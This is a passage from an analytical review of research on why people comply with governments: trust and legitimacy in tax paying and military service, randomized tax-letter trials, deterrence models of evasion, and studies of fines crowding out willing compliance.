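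Bergman accepts much of Levi's theory but thinks taxpayers care more about not being exploited by other taxpayers than about what the government gives them in return. He points out that Chileans had no meaningful representation and few public services under the dictatorship of 1973 to 1990, but still paid more of their taxes than people in most other countries in the region. Fear of a brutal government might also explain their compliance. Chilean compliance was much higher in the 1990s than under the dictatorship, which suggests the ruler's conduct matters too.

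US figures that Bergman cites are a problem for both versions of the theory. Americans report 99.1% of wages and salaries to the tax authority, but sole proprietors report only 67.7% of their income and informal suppliers 18.6%. All of them live under the same government and among the same citizens. The difference probably has more to do with the opportunity to evade, since employers report what they pay their staff and nobody else reports what a street trader earns.

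A government may cause lasting noncompliance by treating some citizens unfairly. D'Attoma (2018), in *Explaining Italian Tax Compliance*, traces tax evasion in Italy partly to the country's nineteenth-century unification. The South had 27% of national output but 32% of the tax base, while most of the spending on schools and railways went to the North. D'Attoma argues that this made southerners distrust the new state, and that weak institutions and corruption later kept trust and efficiency low across the country. The six regions with the highest evasion of a regional business tax around 2000 were all in the South. But the South is also poorer, so this pattern doesn't establish that old grievances are still the cause.

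### Consent to military service

Military service is a harder test of Levi's theory than taxation, because a person who serves may be killed and one more soldier almost never decides a war. Levi studied why young men volunteered or refused to serve in the twentieth-century wars of the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Volunteering for a war is an example of what she calls contingent consent.

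The conditions for contingent consent resemble those for quasi-voluntary compliance. Levi (1997) argues in *The Contingencies of Consent* that people are unlikely to feel obliged to comply if they believe that officials promote immoral policies, ignore their interests or have betrayed them. Citizens also become less willing to comply when they discover that others are failing to contribute. A government can't punish people for failing to volunteer, so it has fewer ways to assure volunteers that others will do their part.

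Canada is one of Levi's main examples. English-speaking Canadians volunteered in high numbers in the world wars, while French-speaking Canadians resisted. She explains that French speakers thought the federal government had broken its promises of bilingual education and respect for their language. They also worried, with good reason, that officers would give orders only in English, which some French Canadians didn't speak. Many believed that the constitution allowed conscription only if an enemy invaded Canada.

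English- and French-speaking Canadians had the same government, so differences between national governments can't explain why English speakers volunteered more readily. But the two groups differed in more than their trust in Ottawa. Many English speakers had family ties to Britain, which might have made them more willing to fight alongside it. French speakers also questioned whether the war was legitimate, so it is hard to say how many would have volunteered if the government had kept its promises about language.

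Levi recognises that refusal is hard to interpret, because a man may avoid service on principle or because he is lazy or afraid. She looks for evidence of shared beliefs in newspaper editorials, sermons and other public statements. These can show what community leaders were saying, but are less reliable evidence of why a particular man stayed at home.

### A survey across Africa

Levi and colleagues tested the importance of trust in government using the 2005 round of the Afrobarometer, a series of opinion surveys in Africa. They excluded Zimbabwe over doubts about the data, so their results tables cover 17 of the 18 countries. Yet the tables list 23,909 people, slightly more than the 23,151 they describe in the text.

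Respondents said whether they agreed that the tax department, the courts and the police always had the right to make people obey. The researchers estimated how acceptance of this right varied with people's views of the government, allowing for differences such as age, employment and possessions. An average respondent had a 74% chance of accepting the authority of the tax department, 78% for the courts and 82% for the police. The table gives the estimated increase in that chance, in percentage points, for respondents whose experience or opinion of the government was favourable rather than unfavourable.

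| Measure | Tax department | Courts | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: the household never went without food | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Competence: the government is honest and enforces the law | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| Fairness: the government treats citizens and the respondent's ethnic group fairly | 11 | 6.2 | 7.9 |

On average, competence made a difference of about 17 points, fairness 8 and performance 2. Levi still holds in *Trustworthy Government* (2022) that governments must demonstrate competence to win willing compliance. But comparing the three estimates is not fair, because the figure for competence reflects a change in several opinions at once, about corruption and about enforcement against both citizens and top officials, while performance depends on a single question about food. That question is a crude measure of what a government provides, since a family may go hungry because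 of a drought.

The enforcement questions are the most interesting for Levi's theory. People who thought the state would act against an ordinary citizen for evading tax were more likely to accept the tax department's authority (a coefficient of 0.327 in the statistical model). This could reflect fear as easily as reassurance. But people who thought the state would act against a top official who evaded tax were also more likely to accept the department's authority (a coefficient of 0.238). Holding that belief would raise a person's chance of accepting it from 74% to about 78%. Few respondents were top officials, so personal fear of punishment is a less likely explanation for this second result, which is better evidence that people want the rules to bind everyone.

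The survey analysis did not directly test whether people comply because they expect other citizens to comply. The survey also measured only people's willingness to defer, not whether they actually complied. Someone can agree that the tax department has the right to collect taxes and still hide half his income.

Levi nonetheless sees the results as evidence that a "virtuous circle" can exist, in which a trustworthy government gains legitimacy, people comply more, and the government can then afford better services. A survey taken at one time can't show this sequence, since people may judge a government more honest and fair because they already support it.

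### Trustworthy governments and legitimate ones

In their 2009 model, Levi and colleagues treated trustworthiness and procedural justice as the sources of legitimacy. Ten years later Levi concluded that trustworthiness is "at best" necessary, and not sufficient, for people to believe that a government is legitimate. People must also accept the justification for who holds power and what they do with it. A foreign occupier might keep its promises, run good clinics and apply its laws evenly, but the population could still deny its right to be there.

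Levi now distinguishes three situations in which people obey.

| What a person believes about the government | When she complies |
|---|---|
| It is neither trustworthy nor legitimate | Only under coercion |
| It is trustworthy | If she believes that it will make free-riders comply |
| It is trustworthy and legitimate | Without coercion, and without assurance that others will comply |

This list leaves out governments that people consider legitimate but don't trust to provide goods and services. Levi notes that monarchies and theocracies may claim legitimacy even when they are far from trustworthy in this respect. If their subjects accept that claim, trustworthiness isn't always necessary for legitimacy either, which may be why she adds "at best".

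She and John Ahlquist studied trade unions in the United States and Australia, where members expect a union to deliver higher wages and safer work, and leaders who fail to do this lose their legitimacy. But some dockworkers' unions also asked members to risk their pay and jobs for strangers, for example by refusing to load ships in protest against apartheid. Good performance alone, such as winning higher wages, would not explain why members agreed. They were more likely to agree where they elected their leaders directly and could argue about the decision beforehand.

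Better government performance does not always produce trust. Levi cites research in which people's expectations explained their trust in government far better than the quality of the services they received. Badly served rural populations often trusted the government more than people with fairly decent services. A government that improves its clinics may therefore gain little trust if people's expectations rise as fast.

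In the town of 100 taxpayers, legitimacy would turn conditional payers into people who always pay. If it converted all 60, 80 people would pay without audits, even if they heard that the other 20 did not. Levi calls the difficulty of testing her three situations "overwhelming", because a researcher would have to change what people believe about their government and then observe whether they comply. In randomised tax trials, researchers usually change only what the tax authority tells people and then see who pays.

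## Threats and appeals compared in tax collection

Tax collection gives researchers a better chance than policing does to compare fear with a sense of duty. A tax office knows who has paid and how much, so researchers don't have to rely on the few drivers who return a questionnaire, or on crime records that depend partly on how officers behave. It also writes to thousands of people every year and can choose at random who gets a warning about audits and who gets an appeal to conscience. San Juan suggests in *Who Pays the Price of Civilization?* that people's reasons for paying or not paying tax may also help explain why they obey the law in general.

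The records show what people paid, though, which may be less than they owed. A plumber who takes cash knows his true income, but the tax office can discover it only through an expensive audit, if at all. Many researchers get around this problem by studying people who are late in paying, but that leaves out everyone who paid on time, presumably including most of those who pay out of duty.

### Why the model predicts more cheating

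In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo extended Becker's model of crime to income tax. Franzoni (1998), in *Tax Evasion And Tax Compliance*, gives a version in which a taxpayer with income *y* decides how much of it to hide. If he hides an amount *e*, his expected utility is

(1 − *a*) × *u*(*y* − *t*(*y* − *e*)) + *a* × *u*(*y* − *ty* − *fte*)

where *t* is the tax rate, *a* is the chance of an audit, *f* is the fine as a multiple of the tax evaded, and *u* is the value he puts on the money he has left. The first half covers the case where nobody audits him and he pays tax only on what he declared. In the second half an auditor finds everything, and he pays the full tax plus the fine.

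Suppose a taxpayer hides $10,000 of income taxed at 20%, which saves him $2,000 if nobody checks. If the chance of an audit is 2% (*a* = 0.02) and the fine equals the tax evaded (*f* = 1), he has a 98% chance of gaining $2,000 and a 2% chance of losing $2,000, for an average gain of $1,920. In general, hiding income pays on average whenever *a*(1 + *f*) is less than 1. To make him break even, the government would have to audit half of all taxpayers or raise the fine to 49 times the tax evaded.

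Adding risk aversion to the model doesn't make it predict full compliance. A cautious taxpayer would hide less income than a bold one, but he would still hide some as long as the odds favoured evasion, unless his aversion to risk were infinite.

People comply much more than this model predicts. In *Nudging for Tax Compliance*, a review of randomised trials, Antinyan and Asatryan (2024) treat this gap as the reason economists started to look for moral motives. But the gap isn't direct evidence of morality, because taxpayers might greatly overestimate how common audits are, or they might have no opportunity to cheat.

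### Early trials in the United States

In a well-known study, *On Legal Sanctions*, Schwartz and Orleans (1967) had interviewers question a few hundred American taxpayers before they filed their returns. Some were asked questions that brought up the penalties for evasion, and others were asked questions that brought up moral reasons for paying. The researchers then compared the incomes the groups declared and found that appeals to duty improved compliance more than reminders of punishment did.

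The groups were small enough that a few people having an unusually good year could noticeably raise a group's average, because incomes vary so widely. Being interviewed is also more demanding than reading a letter, and people who have to talk about why they should pay may persuade themselves.

Minnesota's Department of Revenue tried both approaches on a larger scale in the mid-1990s. *Do Normative Appeals Affect Tax Compliance?* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 2001) examines the moral appeals. The department sent a different letter to each of two large groups of taxpayers and nothing to a control group. The researchers compared how much each group's reported income and tax changed between 1993 and 1994. If reported income had risen by 4% in the control group and 5% in a group that got a letter, for example, they would have attributed the extra percentage point to the letter.

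Blumenthal and colleagues found little evidence that the appeals had an overall effect, although they thought some groups of taxpayers responded. The finding about groups is less secure, because researchers who look at enough groups will usually find a few that differ by chance. The comparison also favored the appeals because the control group received no letter, so an appeal could have appeared to work just by reminding people about their taxes.

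In another part of the experiment, the department told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would certainly examine their returns closely. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998) found that those with low and middle incomes reported more than the control group. The effect was much stronger among those whose sources of income gave them more opportunity to evade.

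High-income taxpayers did the opposite, and their reported income fell sharply compared with the control group's. Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that an audit can work like a negotiation. A wealthy taxpayer who knows an audit is coming may declare a low figure as an opening offer and expect to settle for more. This couldn't happen in Allingham and Sandmo's model, where an audit always uncovers the taxpayer's true income, so nobody would evade if an audit were certain.

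The Minnesota experiment also used a far stronger threat than a tax office could make to everyone. Its results are fair evidence that many people declare more when they expect an audit, but weaker evidence about the effect of the vague warnings that tax offices more often send.

### Income that someone else reports

The Minnesota results suggested that opportunity matters a great deal, and a trial in Denmark showed how much. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), by Henrik Kleven and colleagues, describes the trial, which included more than 40,000 taxpayers. The Danish tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year it sent audit warnings to randomly chosen people in both halves.

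The auditors found almost no evasion on income that third parties such as employers and banks had reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that people reported themselves. Earlier audits and warning letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on the income that third parties reported.

Antinyan and Asatryan explain that the tax authority has reliable information about what these people owe. Employers report wages, and businesses report what they paid suppliers so that they can deduct the cost. If a nurse leaves her salary off her tax return, the tax office can compare the return with the hospital's report and will almost certainly notice, so her chance of detection is much higher than 2%.

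This explains much of the puzzle. If *a* stands for the chance of detection rather than the chance of a random audit, it is close to 1 for wages, and any fine makes evasion unprofitable on average. A country can therefore have very high tax compliance even if its citizens are not unusually honest or fond of their government.

The Danish results don't show that the nurse pays because she fears a fine. She may be glad to pay, but her return can't show this because she would have paid either way. Third-party reporting also works only if someone involved is honest or afraid of an inspection. A builder and his only employee, for example, can agree on a low official wage and settle the rest in cash.

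To find out how much people pay willingly, researchers need a tax that people can easily evade and that nobody enforces.

### A tax without enforcement

*Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (2016), by Nadja Dwenger and colleagues, examines a local church tax in Germany that members legally owed but the church had never enforced. The researchers had records of both what members owed and what they paid, so they did not have to estimate true liability. About a fifth of members paid at least what they owed. More people paid when the researchers sent letters introducing a threat of enforcement.

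The first result is some of the best evidence that people pay tax for reasons other than fear. But those reasons have a limited effect, since about four-fifths of church members paid less than they owed. The share who paid in full is close to the 23% of participants in Gächter and colleagues' traffic-light experiment who followed the rule whatever others did. This may be a coincidence, because paying a church tax has little in common with stopping at a red light on a screen.

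The share of people who would pay an unenforced tax to the state could be lower than a fifth. Church members can feel a loyalty to their parish that they don't feel to a finance ministry, and some may not have realised that nobody would pursue them if they didn't pay.

Dwenger and colleagues' estimate could also be too low as a measure of how many people pay an ordinary tax willingly, because it leaves out Levi's conditional payers, who stop once they see that others aren't paying. The study measured how much people pay without deterrence, which isn't quite the same as how much of normal compliance is due to duty.

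### What letters achieve on average

Most tax trials since Minnesota have tested letters, and the results vary. *Deterrence and Moral Persuasion Effects on Corporate Tax Compliance* (Ariel 2012) reported a trial with 4,395 companies in Israel. According to Feldman, neither moral arguments nor threats of penalties significantly improved the companies' tax reporting.

Antinyan and Asatryan combined the results of such trials from about 40 countries and sorted the messages into three main kinds. Reminders mention only the tax and the deadline. Moral appeals give people a reason to pay other than punishment. For example, a Swiss commune told its 6,226 inhabitants that it would suffer greatly if taxpayers did not contribute, and another letter told people that nine out of ten pay on time. Threats mention audits or penalties. An Argentine municipality warned that an unpaid debt of 1,000 pesos would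 cost another 268 pesos by the end of the year and could lead to legal action.

The main estimates come from 44 papers.

| What taxpayers received | Share who complied | Increase over the reminder alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | – |
| A reminder | 27.7% | – |
| A reminder with a moral appeal | 29.1% | 1.4 points |
| A reminder with a threat | 30.9% | 3.2 points |

Threats thus added more than twice as much as moral appeals did. When Antinyan and Asatryan compared messages within the same trial, threats still came out 2.4 points ahead, so the difference isn't just a result of researchers testing threats in more favourable places. They also found that appeals that mentioned public services, appeals that mentioned other people's behaviour, and general appeals to morality each did worse than threats, and none was clearly better than the others.

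But none of the messages raised compliance very much. Even with a threat, about 69 people in 100 did not comply. This is partly because more than half of the trials involved late payers, which is also why the share who complied without a letter was so low. The letters raised compliance by about 2.7 percentage points more among late payers than among taxpayers in general. Their effects were weaker when researchers measured them more than two months later.

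The true effects may be smaller still. Over 60% of the estimates close to the threshold for statistical significance fell on the significant side, where about half should have. This suggests that researchers sometimes chose which results to report. Antinyan and Asatryan found no clear sign that this differed between kinds of message, so it probably doesn't explain why threats came out ahead. But it matters for moral appeals, because their estimated effect is already small. In an earlier version of the review, which used 45 trials, Antinyan and Asatryan concluded that moral appeals were ineffective on average when the control group received a neutral letter. They reported the small positive effect in the version published in 2025.

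The comparison also favours threats because Antinyan and Asatryan counted any letter containing a threat as a threat, even if it made a moral appeal too. A threat may also work by reassuring willing payers that others will have to pay, as Levi argues audits do. The extra 3.2 points could therefore reflect reassurance as well as fear, and the trials can't separate the two.

These uncertainties don't matter much to an official deciding what to put in next month's letters. If she cares only about how many people pay, a reminder with a threat is the best choice on the current evidence. It is harder to tell whether the trials help explain why most people comply.

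### Tax offenders and fair treatment

Surveys of taxpayers give a very different impression from the letter trials. Murphy, Bradford and Jackson (2016), in *Motivating compliance behavior among offenders*, surveyed 359 tax offenders three times. Those who thought the tax authority had treated them fairly were more likely to meet their later tax obligations. Belief in the authority's legitimacy accounted for part of this relationship, as did social identity, which seemed to matter slightly more.

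The role of identity fits Lind and Tyler's emphasis on standing but conflicts with Pósch's experiments on policing. Neither result is decisive, because Pósch didn't study tax and Murphy and colleagues didn't run an experiment.

Perceived risk of punishment played only a small part in the tax offenders' compliance, and those who expected punishment were slightly less likely to comply. Murphy and colleagues conclude that normative concerns dominate taxpayers' decisions.

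A survey can't fully support that conclusion. People who intend to keep evading have good reason to think they may get caught, so evasion could cause the expectation of punishment. An offender who accepts that he was wrong may also be more likely to think the tax office treated him fairly and to pay next time. Surveying the same people three times helps establish whether the belief or the behavior came first, but it doesn't rule out an influence like remorse that affects both. The letter trials don't have this problem, because the people who received the threat were chosen at random.

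The survey does have an important advantage over the letter trials. Murphy and colleagues asked about people's actual experience of the tax office, whereas the trials changed only a few sentences in a letter. For *Procedural justice and tax compliance*, Murphy interviewed 29 Australians who had invested in tax schemes and then received demands for back taxes. Many said they had defied the demands because the tax office's procedures were unfair. A paragraph about schools and hospitals would probably not have changed their minds.

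### Why weak letters don't refute Tyler or Levi

A letter that says paying tax is the right thing to do offers no procedural justice in Tyler's sense, because it gives the taxpayer no chance to explain her side. If she has spent three years arguing with an official who won't answer her questions, a friendly tone may only annoy her.

In Levi's theory, compliance depends on the ruler being trustworthy and other people paying, and a letter doesn't bring about either condition. If a town's roads are full of holes, a letter about how taxes pay for roads doesn't repair them. A letter stating that nine out of ten people pay could persuade more residents to pay if it is true and they don't already know it, but it is more likely to damage the tax office's credibility in a town where everyone knows somebody who cheats.

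Antinyan and Asatryan accept much of this argument. They think financial motives may well matter more than moral ones, but also that moral motives may be very important and simply hard to change by letter. Governments would then have to make real improvements, such as providing better public services or making sure everyone pays a fair share. They see some support for this in the finding that letters work less well in low-income countries. That support is thin, because the finding covers all kinds of letters, and threats may also be less convincing where the tax office rarely carries them out.

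The objection also seems to apply to threatening letters, which work better even though they don't change the chance of an audit. The difference is that taxpayers know a tax office can audit them, so they can believe a warning even if they have never met an inspector. The office can't by itself make the government honest or get the neighbours to pay. Threats may therefore be easier to put in a letter, even if legitimacy matters more for compliance.

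If supporters of Tyler and Levi use this objection to discount weak letters, they can't cite successful letters as evidence for the theories. Without the letter trials, the case for legitimacy in tax rests mainly on surveys, interviews and comparisons between countries, which can't easily separate cause from effect. The later trials justify less confidence than Kornhauser (2007) expressed in a review prepared for the US National Taxpayer Advocate. Kornhauser wrote that the literature "clearly indicates" a major role for tax morale, while admitting that some of the data were inconclusive.

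### What a fair test would need

A fair test would have to change how a tax office behaves, not just what it writes. One possible treatment is the Australian Taxation Office's Compliance Model, which *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Braithwaite, 2007) describes as a pyramid. Officials start at the bottom with education, information and dialogue, explain why they disapprove of noncompliance, and take objections seriously. They move up to audits and prosecution only if the taxpayer makes no genuine effort to comply, and move back down once the taxpayer cooperates. A government could randomly choose which local offices adopt this approach first, then compare their tax receipts with those of the remaining offices.

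The researchers would need to check that officials had changed what they did. Braithwaite recounts an Australian attempt to build a cooperative relationship with used-car dealers, in which tax officers visited them to check their business registrations. The dealers didn't believe this was the reason for the visits, because the government already had those details. The officers weren't sure whether to ignore signs of evasion, and some visits led to enforcement action. If compliance had fallen afterwards, blaming fair treatment would have been a mistake, because the dealers had reason to think they hadn't been treated fairly.

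The test would also need real differences in the risk of an audit. Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz (2024) provide a useful model in *How to Improve Small Firms' Payroll Tax Compliance?*. They randomly told small firms that their chance of an audit was 1%, 10%, 40% or 60%, and also tested several moral appeals. Varying the odds this way can show whether compliance rises steadily with the risk or only above some threshold, such as the 30% that Tyler attributes to Paternoster. Auditing firms at the announced rates would also keep them from concluding that the warnings were empty.

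Some offices should combine fairer treatment with more audits, since the two may affect each other. *The Effect of Perceived Deterrence on Compliance with Authorities* reports a survey and an experiment in which procedural justice and deterrence each strengthened the other's effect. A trial could test this properly by comparing four groups: one with fairer treatment, one with more audits, one with both and one with neither. Without the combined group, researchers might conclude that fair treatment was useless when it would have worked well alongside a credible threat.

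Researchers comparing threats with appeals should study income that people report themselves, because hardly anyone can evade tax on wages. They should include both late payers and people who normally pay on time, and audit a random sample of every group at the end to find out what people really owed. They would also have to follow taxpayers for several years, since opinions of a government may change slowly.

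Finally, they would have to measure how much each treatment changed people's beliefs. Suppose a threat raises people's estimate of the audit risk by half a standard deviation and payment by 3.2 points, while a moral appeal raises belief in the government's legitimacy by a tenth of a standard deviation and payment by 1.4 points. The threat raises payment more. But if each effect came entirely through the belief and was proportional to the change in it, a full standard deviation increase in perceived risk would raise payment by 6.4 points, and the same increase in perceived legitimacy would raise it by 14. These numbers are invented, and real ones could just as easily show a larger effect for fear. Antinyan and Asatryan call for better measurement of what taxpayers believe before they receive a letter, which would be a first step towards measuring these changes.

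## When punishment weakens willing compliance and when it supports it

When a tax office combines fair treatment with more audits, each may make the other more effective, or the audits may make honest people less willing to pay. Tyler reports that psychologists such as Edward Deci have long argued that penalties weaken people's inner reasons for acting. If so, governments may have to choose between fear and consent, although almost all rely on both.

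A fine can raise compliance even as it reduces the number of people who comply willingly. Suppose 80 of a town's 100 residents sort their rubbish willingly and the other 20 don't sort it at all. The council introduces a fine, and ten of the willing residents come to see sorting only as a way to avoid paying it. Now 70 people are willing, and the other 30 will sort only if the fine deters them. If it deters 15 of them, 85 people sort their rubbish and the council concludes that the fine worked. If it deters only three, the total drops to 73. In either case, if the council later abolishes the fine and the ten don't recover their old attitude, only 70 people will sort their rubbish.

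### The day-care fines

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes the best-known case of a fine that backfired. The study covered ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents had to collect their children by four o'clock. The contract specified no consequence for lateness, and a teacher had to wait when parents were late.

After four weeks of counting late arrivals, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came at least ten minutes late owed 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. The money went to the owner, not to the teacher who had waited. Twelve weeks later the centres cancelled the fine without explanation. The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week.

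| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness climbed for three or four weeks, settled at about twice its old level, and stayed there after the fine ended. With about 34 children at each centre, late pick-ups rose from roughly 5% to 11% of the total, so most parents were still punctual.

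One explanation is that parents had felt they shouldn't take advantage of a teacher's kindness, and the fine turned her time into something they could buy. This is the usual reading of the study, and why people cite it as evidence of crowding out. The fine was also cheap. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so a parent who came half an hour late paid about the market rate.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer another explanation, which doesn't involve morality. Before the fine, parents didn't know what the owner might do if they were late too often. She might even have expelled their child. When she announced a small fine, they inferred that this was the worst she would do. If parents reasoned this way, the fine made them less afraid rather than weakening their sense of duty.

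The information explanation accounts more easily for why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, because parents who had learned that the owner was lenient had no reason to forget it. The moral explanation needs an extra assumption, which Gneezy and Rustichini phrase as "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They also suggest that lateness may sustain itself, since a teacher who is already waiting for three children loses little by waiting for a fourth. They conclude that their data can't show which explanation is right. The study is therefore good evidence that a small fine can backfire, though the evidence that it does so by destroying a sense of duty is weak.

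In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres and recorded each family's lateness. Late pick-ups again rose under a 10-shekel fine and rose slightly further after it ended. The increase was larger among families who had already been late more often. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the fine mainly corrupted the most conscientious parents, although frequent latecomers may have had more occasions to use late pick-up as a paid service. The result is unpublished, and survey experiments have not reproduced it. When asked how they would act in a similar situation, respondents said that a fine would make them more punctual.

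Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found the opposite with real parents in Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town that began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of almost 40%.

The town had included parents in the working group that designed the penalty. It justified the fine by describing the trouble lateness caused staff, and said little about money. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin think these features prevented crowding out and may even have strengthened the parents' sense of duty.

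The possibility of exclusion also matters for the information explanation, because parents in Haifa could conclude that nothing worse than a fine would happen, while parents in Asnières knew that exclusion was possible. The French study can't show which feature made the difference, because the town introduced them all together. The study also had no comparison group, and lateness was already rare in the town, at about 0.6% of pick-ups.

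### Prices, distrust and control

The economist Bruno Frey made crowding out a general theory of how governments lose willing compliance. According to Braithwaite, he and Lars Feld describe taxation as a psychological contract, which the state breaks when it treats citizens as suspects. Citizens become more willing to pay when the state keeps its side of the contract and lets them take part in decisions, and they may then pay even if they receive less in public services than they contribute.

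Deschamps and Pénin mention two findings that Frey and his colleagues used to support this view. People cheated less on their taxes where the authorities did not assume they were cheats, and Swiss citizens were less willing to accept a nuclear waste site nearby when offered money for it. The waste-site case involves a payment instead of a punishment, so it shows only that money can displace a civic motive. The tax finding is more relevant, but the authorities' trust may be a response to taxpayers' honesty as well as a cause of it.

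A penalty can therefore weaken willing compliance in several ways, which call for different remedies. If people see a fine as a price, the government can raise it or make clear that paying doesn't make the behaviour acceptable. If they see it as a sign of distrust, a higher fine could make things worse, and involving them in the decision might help more. *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* describes a similar signal, in which an enforced policy suggests that citizens are subordinates in a hierarchy, while a voluntary one suggests that they belong to a community.

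People may also resent losing a choice, even when they would have chosen what the government wants. The economist Samuel Bowles told Mother Jones (2026) that people don't feel controlled by a higher price. A tax on petrol might therefore provoke less resentment than a ban on cars, though it might make pollution seem like something drivers can buy.

### Enforced and voluntary rules in Germany

Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, studied this resentment during the pandemic by surveying 4,799 people in Germany in April and May 2020. Respondents rated how far they agreed to do five things, such as wear a mask or get vaccinated, on a scale from 0 to 4. They gave one rating for a strong government recommendation and another for a compulsory rule that the government would check.

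Agreement was lower under enforcement than when compliance was voluntary for a contact-tracing app, vaccination and limits on social contact, and about the same for masks and travel restrictions. It should have been higher under enforcement if penalties mainly reassured people that others would do their part, as Levi's theory suggests. For the app, 36% fully agreed to use it if it were voluntary and 18% if it were compulsory. Depending on the measure, 25% to 40% of respondents agreed less under enforcement, a reaction economists call control aversion, while 12% to 28% agreed more.

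People who distrusted the government were more control-averse. People who thought that most people can be trusted were also more control-averse, perhaps because they saw enforcement as an insult to citizens who would have behaved well anyway. Both results fit the idea that people take enforcement as a sign of how the government sees them.

Germans who had lived under the East German regime were less averse to control than those from the West, and for most measures the difference was larger among older people. Schmelz concludes that experiencing coercion can make people less averse to it. However, they may not support enforced rules more willingly. Some could have learned under the old regime that objecting achieves nothing, in which case their compliance would be closer to resigned obedience.

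Schmelz measured agreement to separate people's own motives from their obedience to the law. Someone can hate a mask rule and still wear a mask, and she cites evidence that the great majority of Germans said they would obey one. Her results are therefore evidence that compulsion reduces willingness, not that it reduces compliance. The answers about voluntary behaviour were realistic, at least for the app. Six weeks after launch, people had downloaded it onto about 37% of compatible phones, close to the 36% who had fully agreed to use it.

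Schmelz and Bowles (2026), in *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, found that the average loss of agreement under compulsion was 52% greater for five climate measures than for the five Covid measures. They asked 3,306 Germans about climate measures such as giving up short flights and keeping cars out of city centres. When the government only recommended heating living rooms to no more than 21°C, 63% agreed to do so, but only 25% agreed if it enforced the limit.

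More altruistic respondents agreed more with voluntary measures but were also more control-averse. The crowding-out theory predicts this, since an entirely selfish person has no public spirit to lose. However, the strongest predictor of aversion to the climate rules was feeling that they restricted one's freedom. For masks and travel limits, enforcement increased agreement among people who didn't feel this way, and also among those who strongly believed that the measures worked.

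Persuading people that a rule works might therefore make them resent it less. But Schmelz and Bowles point out that resentment could instead lead people to doubt that the rule works. A keen driver who hates the idea of a car ban may take comfort in believing that car bans achieve nothing. For the most personal climate rules, on meat and room temperature, believing in the policy did not seem to reduce aversion at all.

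### Punishment that provokes defiance

People who think a punishment degrades them may break the law more afterwards. Lawrence Sherman set out a theory of this defiance in 1993. He argued it is most likely when an offender thinks the sanction is unfair, has weak ties to the people imposing it, and feels they are condemning him as a person and not just what he did. If the offender also refuses to feel ashamed, he may take pride in defying them. An offender with stronger ties who accepts the shame is more likely to stop.

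Under this explanation, unlike the price explanation, a penalty's meaning matters more than its size. A shoplifter whom a magistrate calls "scum" may leave court angrier than one who gets a larger fine and a respectful hearing. The explanation also fits Lind and Tyler's emphasis on people's standing in their group.

The Milwaukee domestic violence experiment, in which Paternoster linked fair treatment to less reoffending, also gives defiance theory some support. Sherman found that arrest was followed by less repeat violence than a warning among employed men, but by more among unemployed men. This is what one would expect if ties to the community determine how people react to punishment. But unemployed men may also have had less to lose from another arrest, so deterrence theory could explain the result without defiance.

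### Sanctions that people accept

Tyler thinks authorities may be able to use force without losing legitimacy if they use it fairly. He cites Peter Verboon and Marius van Dijke, who found that severe sanctions increased compliance more when people thought the authority's procedures were fair. A driver is less likely to take a large fine as an insult if the officer lets her explain herself and fines everyone else who ran the light. Tyler also cites the three-city policing trial, but it is weaker support because belief in police legitimacy did not measurably rise.

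Punishment can also improve people's opinion of an authority. In his 2009 lecture, Tyler acknowledges that punishing wrongdoers effectively may show the wider community that the police are competent, and so encourage people to help the police. Many of these people, like the willing taxpayers in Levi's theory, would not have broken the rule anyway, so a study of offenders could easily miss the effect.

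In 2008, the psychologist Erich Kirchler and his colleagues combined both motives in one model of tax compliance, the "slippery slope" framework. In the model, compliance depends on people's trust in the tax authority and on the authority's power to detect and punish evasion. Where both are low, people evade whenever it pays. Raising trust produces voluntary compliance and raising power produces enforced compliance, so a government can achieve high compliance either way.

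Trust and power also affect each other in this model. Audits that catch wealthy evaders may increase trust because honest taxpayers feel protected. If auditors instead treat every shopkeeper as a suspect, trust may fall, and the authority would then need more power to collect the same amount of tax.

Larissa Batrancea and colleagues tested the model in 44 countries with more than 14,000 participants. Each participant read about a tax authority with high or low trust and high or low power, then said how much tax they would pay. Both trust and power increased intended compliance across the countries. Trust had a stronger effect than power on voluntary compliance, while the reverse was true for enforced compliance.

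Trust and power each added less when the other was already high. An authority with both still did better than an authority with only one, so this need not mean that one crowded out the other. If trust alone would persuade 85 people out of 100 to pay, power can add at most 15 more. The result conflicts with *The Effect of Perceived Deterrence on Compliance with Authorities*, where fairness and deterrence strengthened each other. The 44-country study measured intentions towards an imaginary government, so it can't show whether a real audit campaign would leave trust intact.

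### Starting with persuasion

The Australian tax office tries to keep trust and power compatible by using a pyramid of responses that runs from persuasion up to prosecution. The pyramid comes from responsive regulation, a theory that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite published in 1992. Taxpayers know about the penalties at the top, so the threat can work even if officials don't mention it in every conversation, and those who already want to comply need never feel distrusted by the office.

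The approach assumes that most offenders have a conscience that a good official can appeal to. Valerie Braithwaite describes research that distinguished three selves in people who had joined tax avoidance schemes: one that "thinks morally", one that "feels oppressed" and one that "takes control". The official's task is to bring out the moral self and calm the oppressed one. This would be a way to avoid the defiance Sherman describes.

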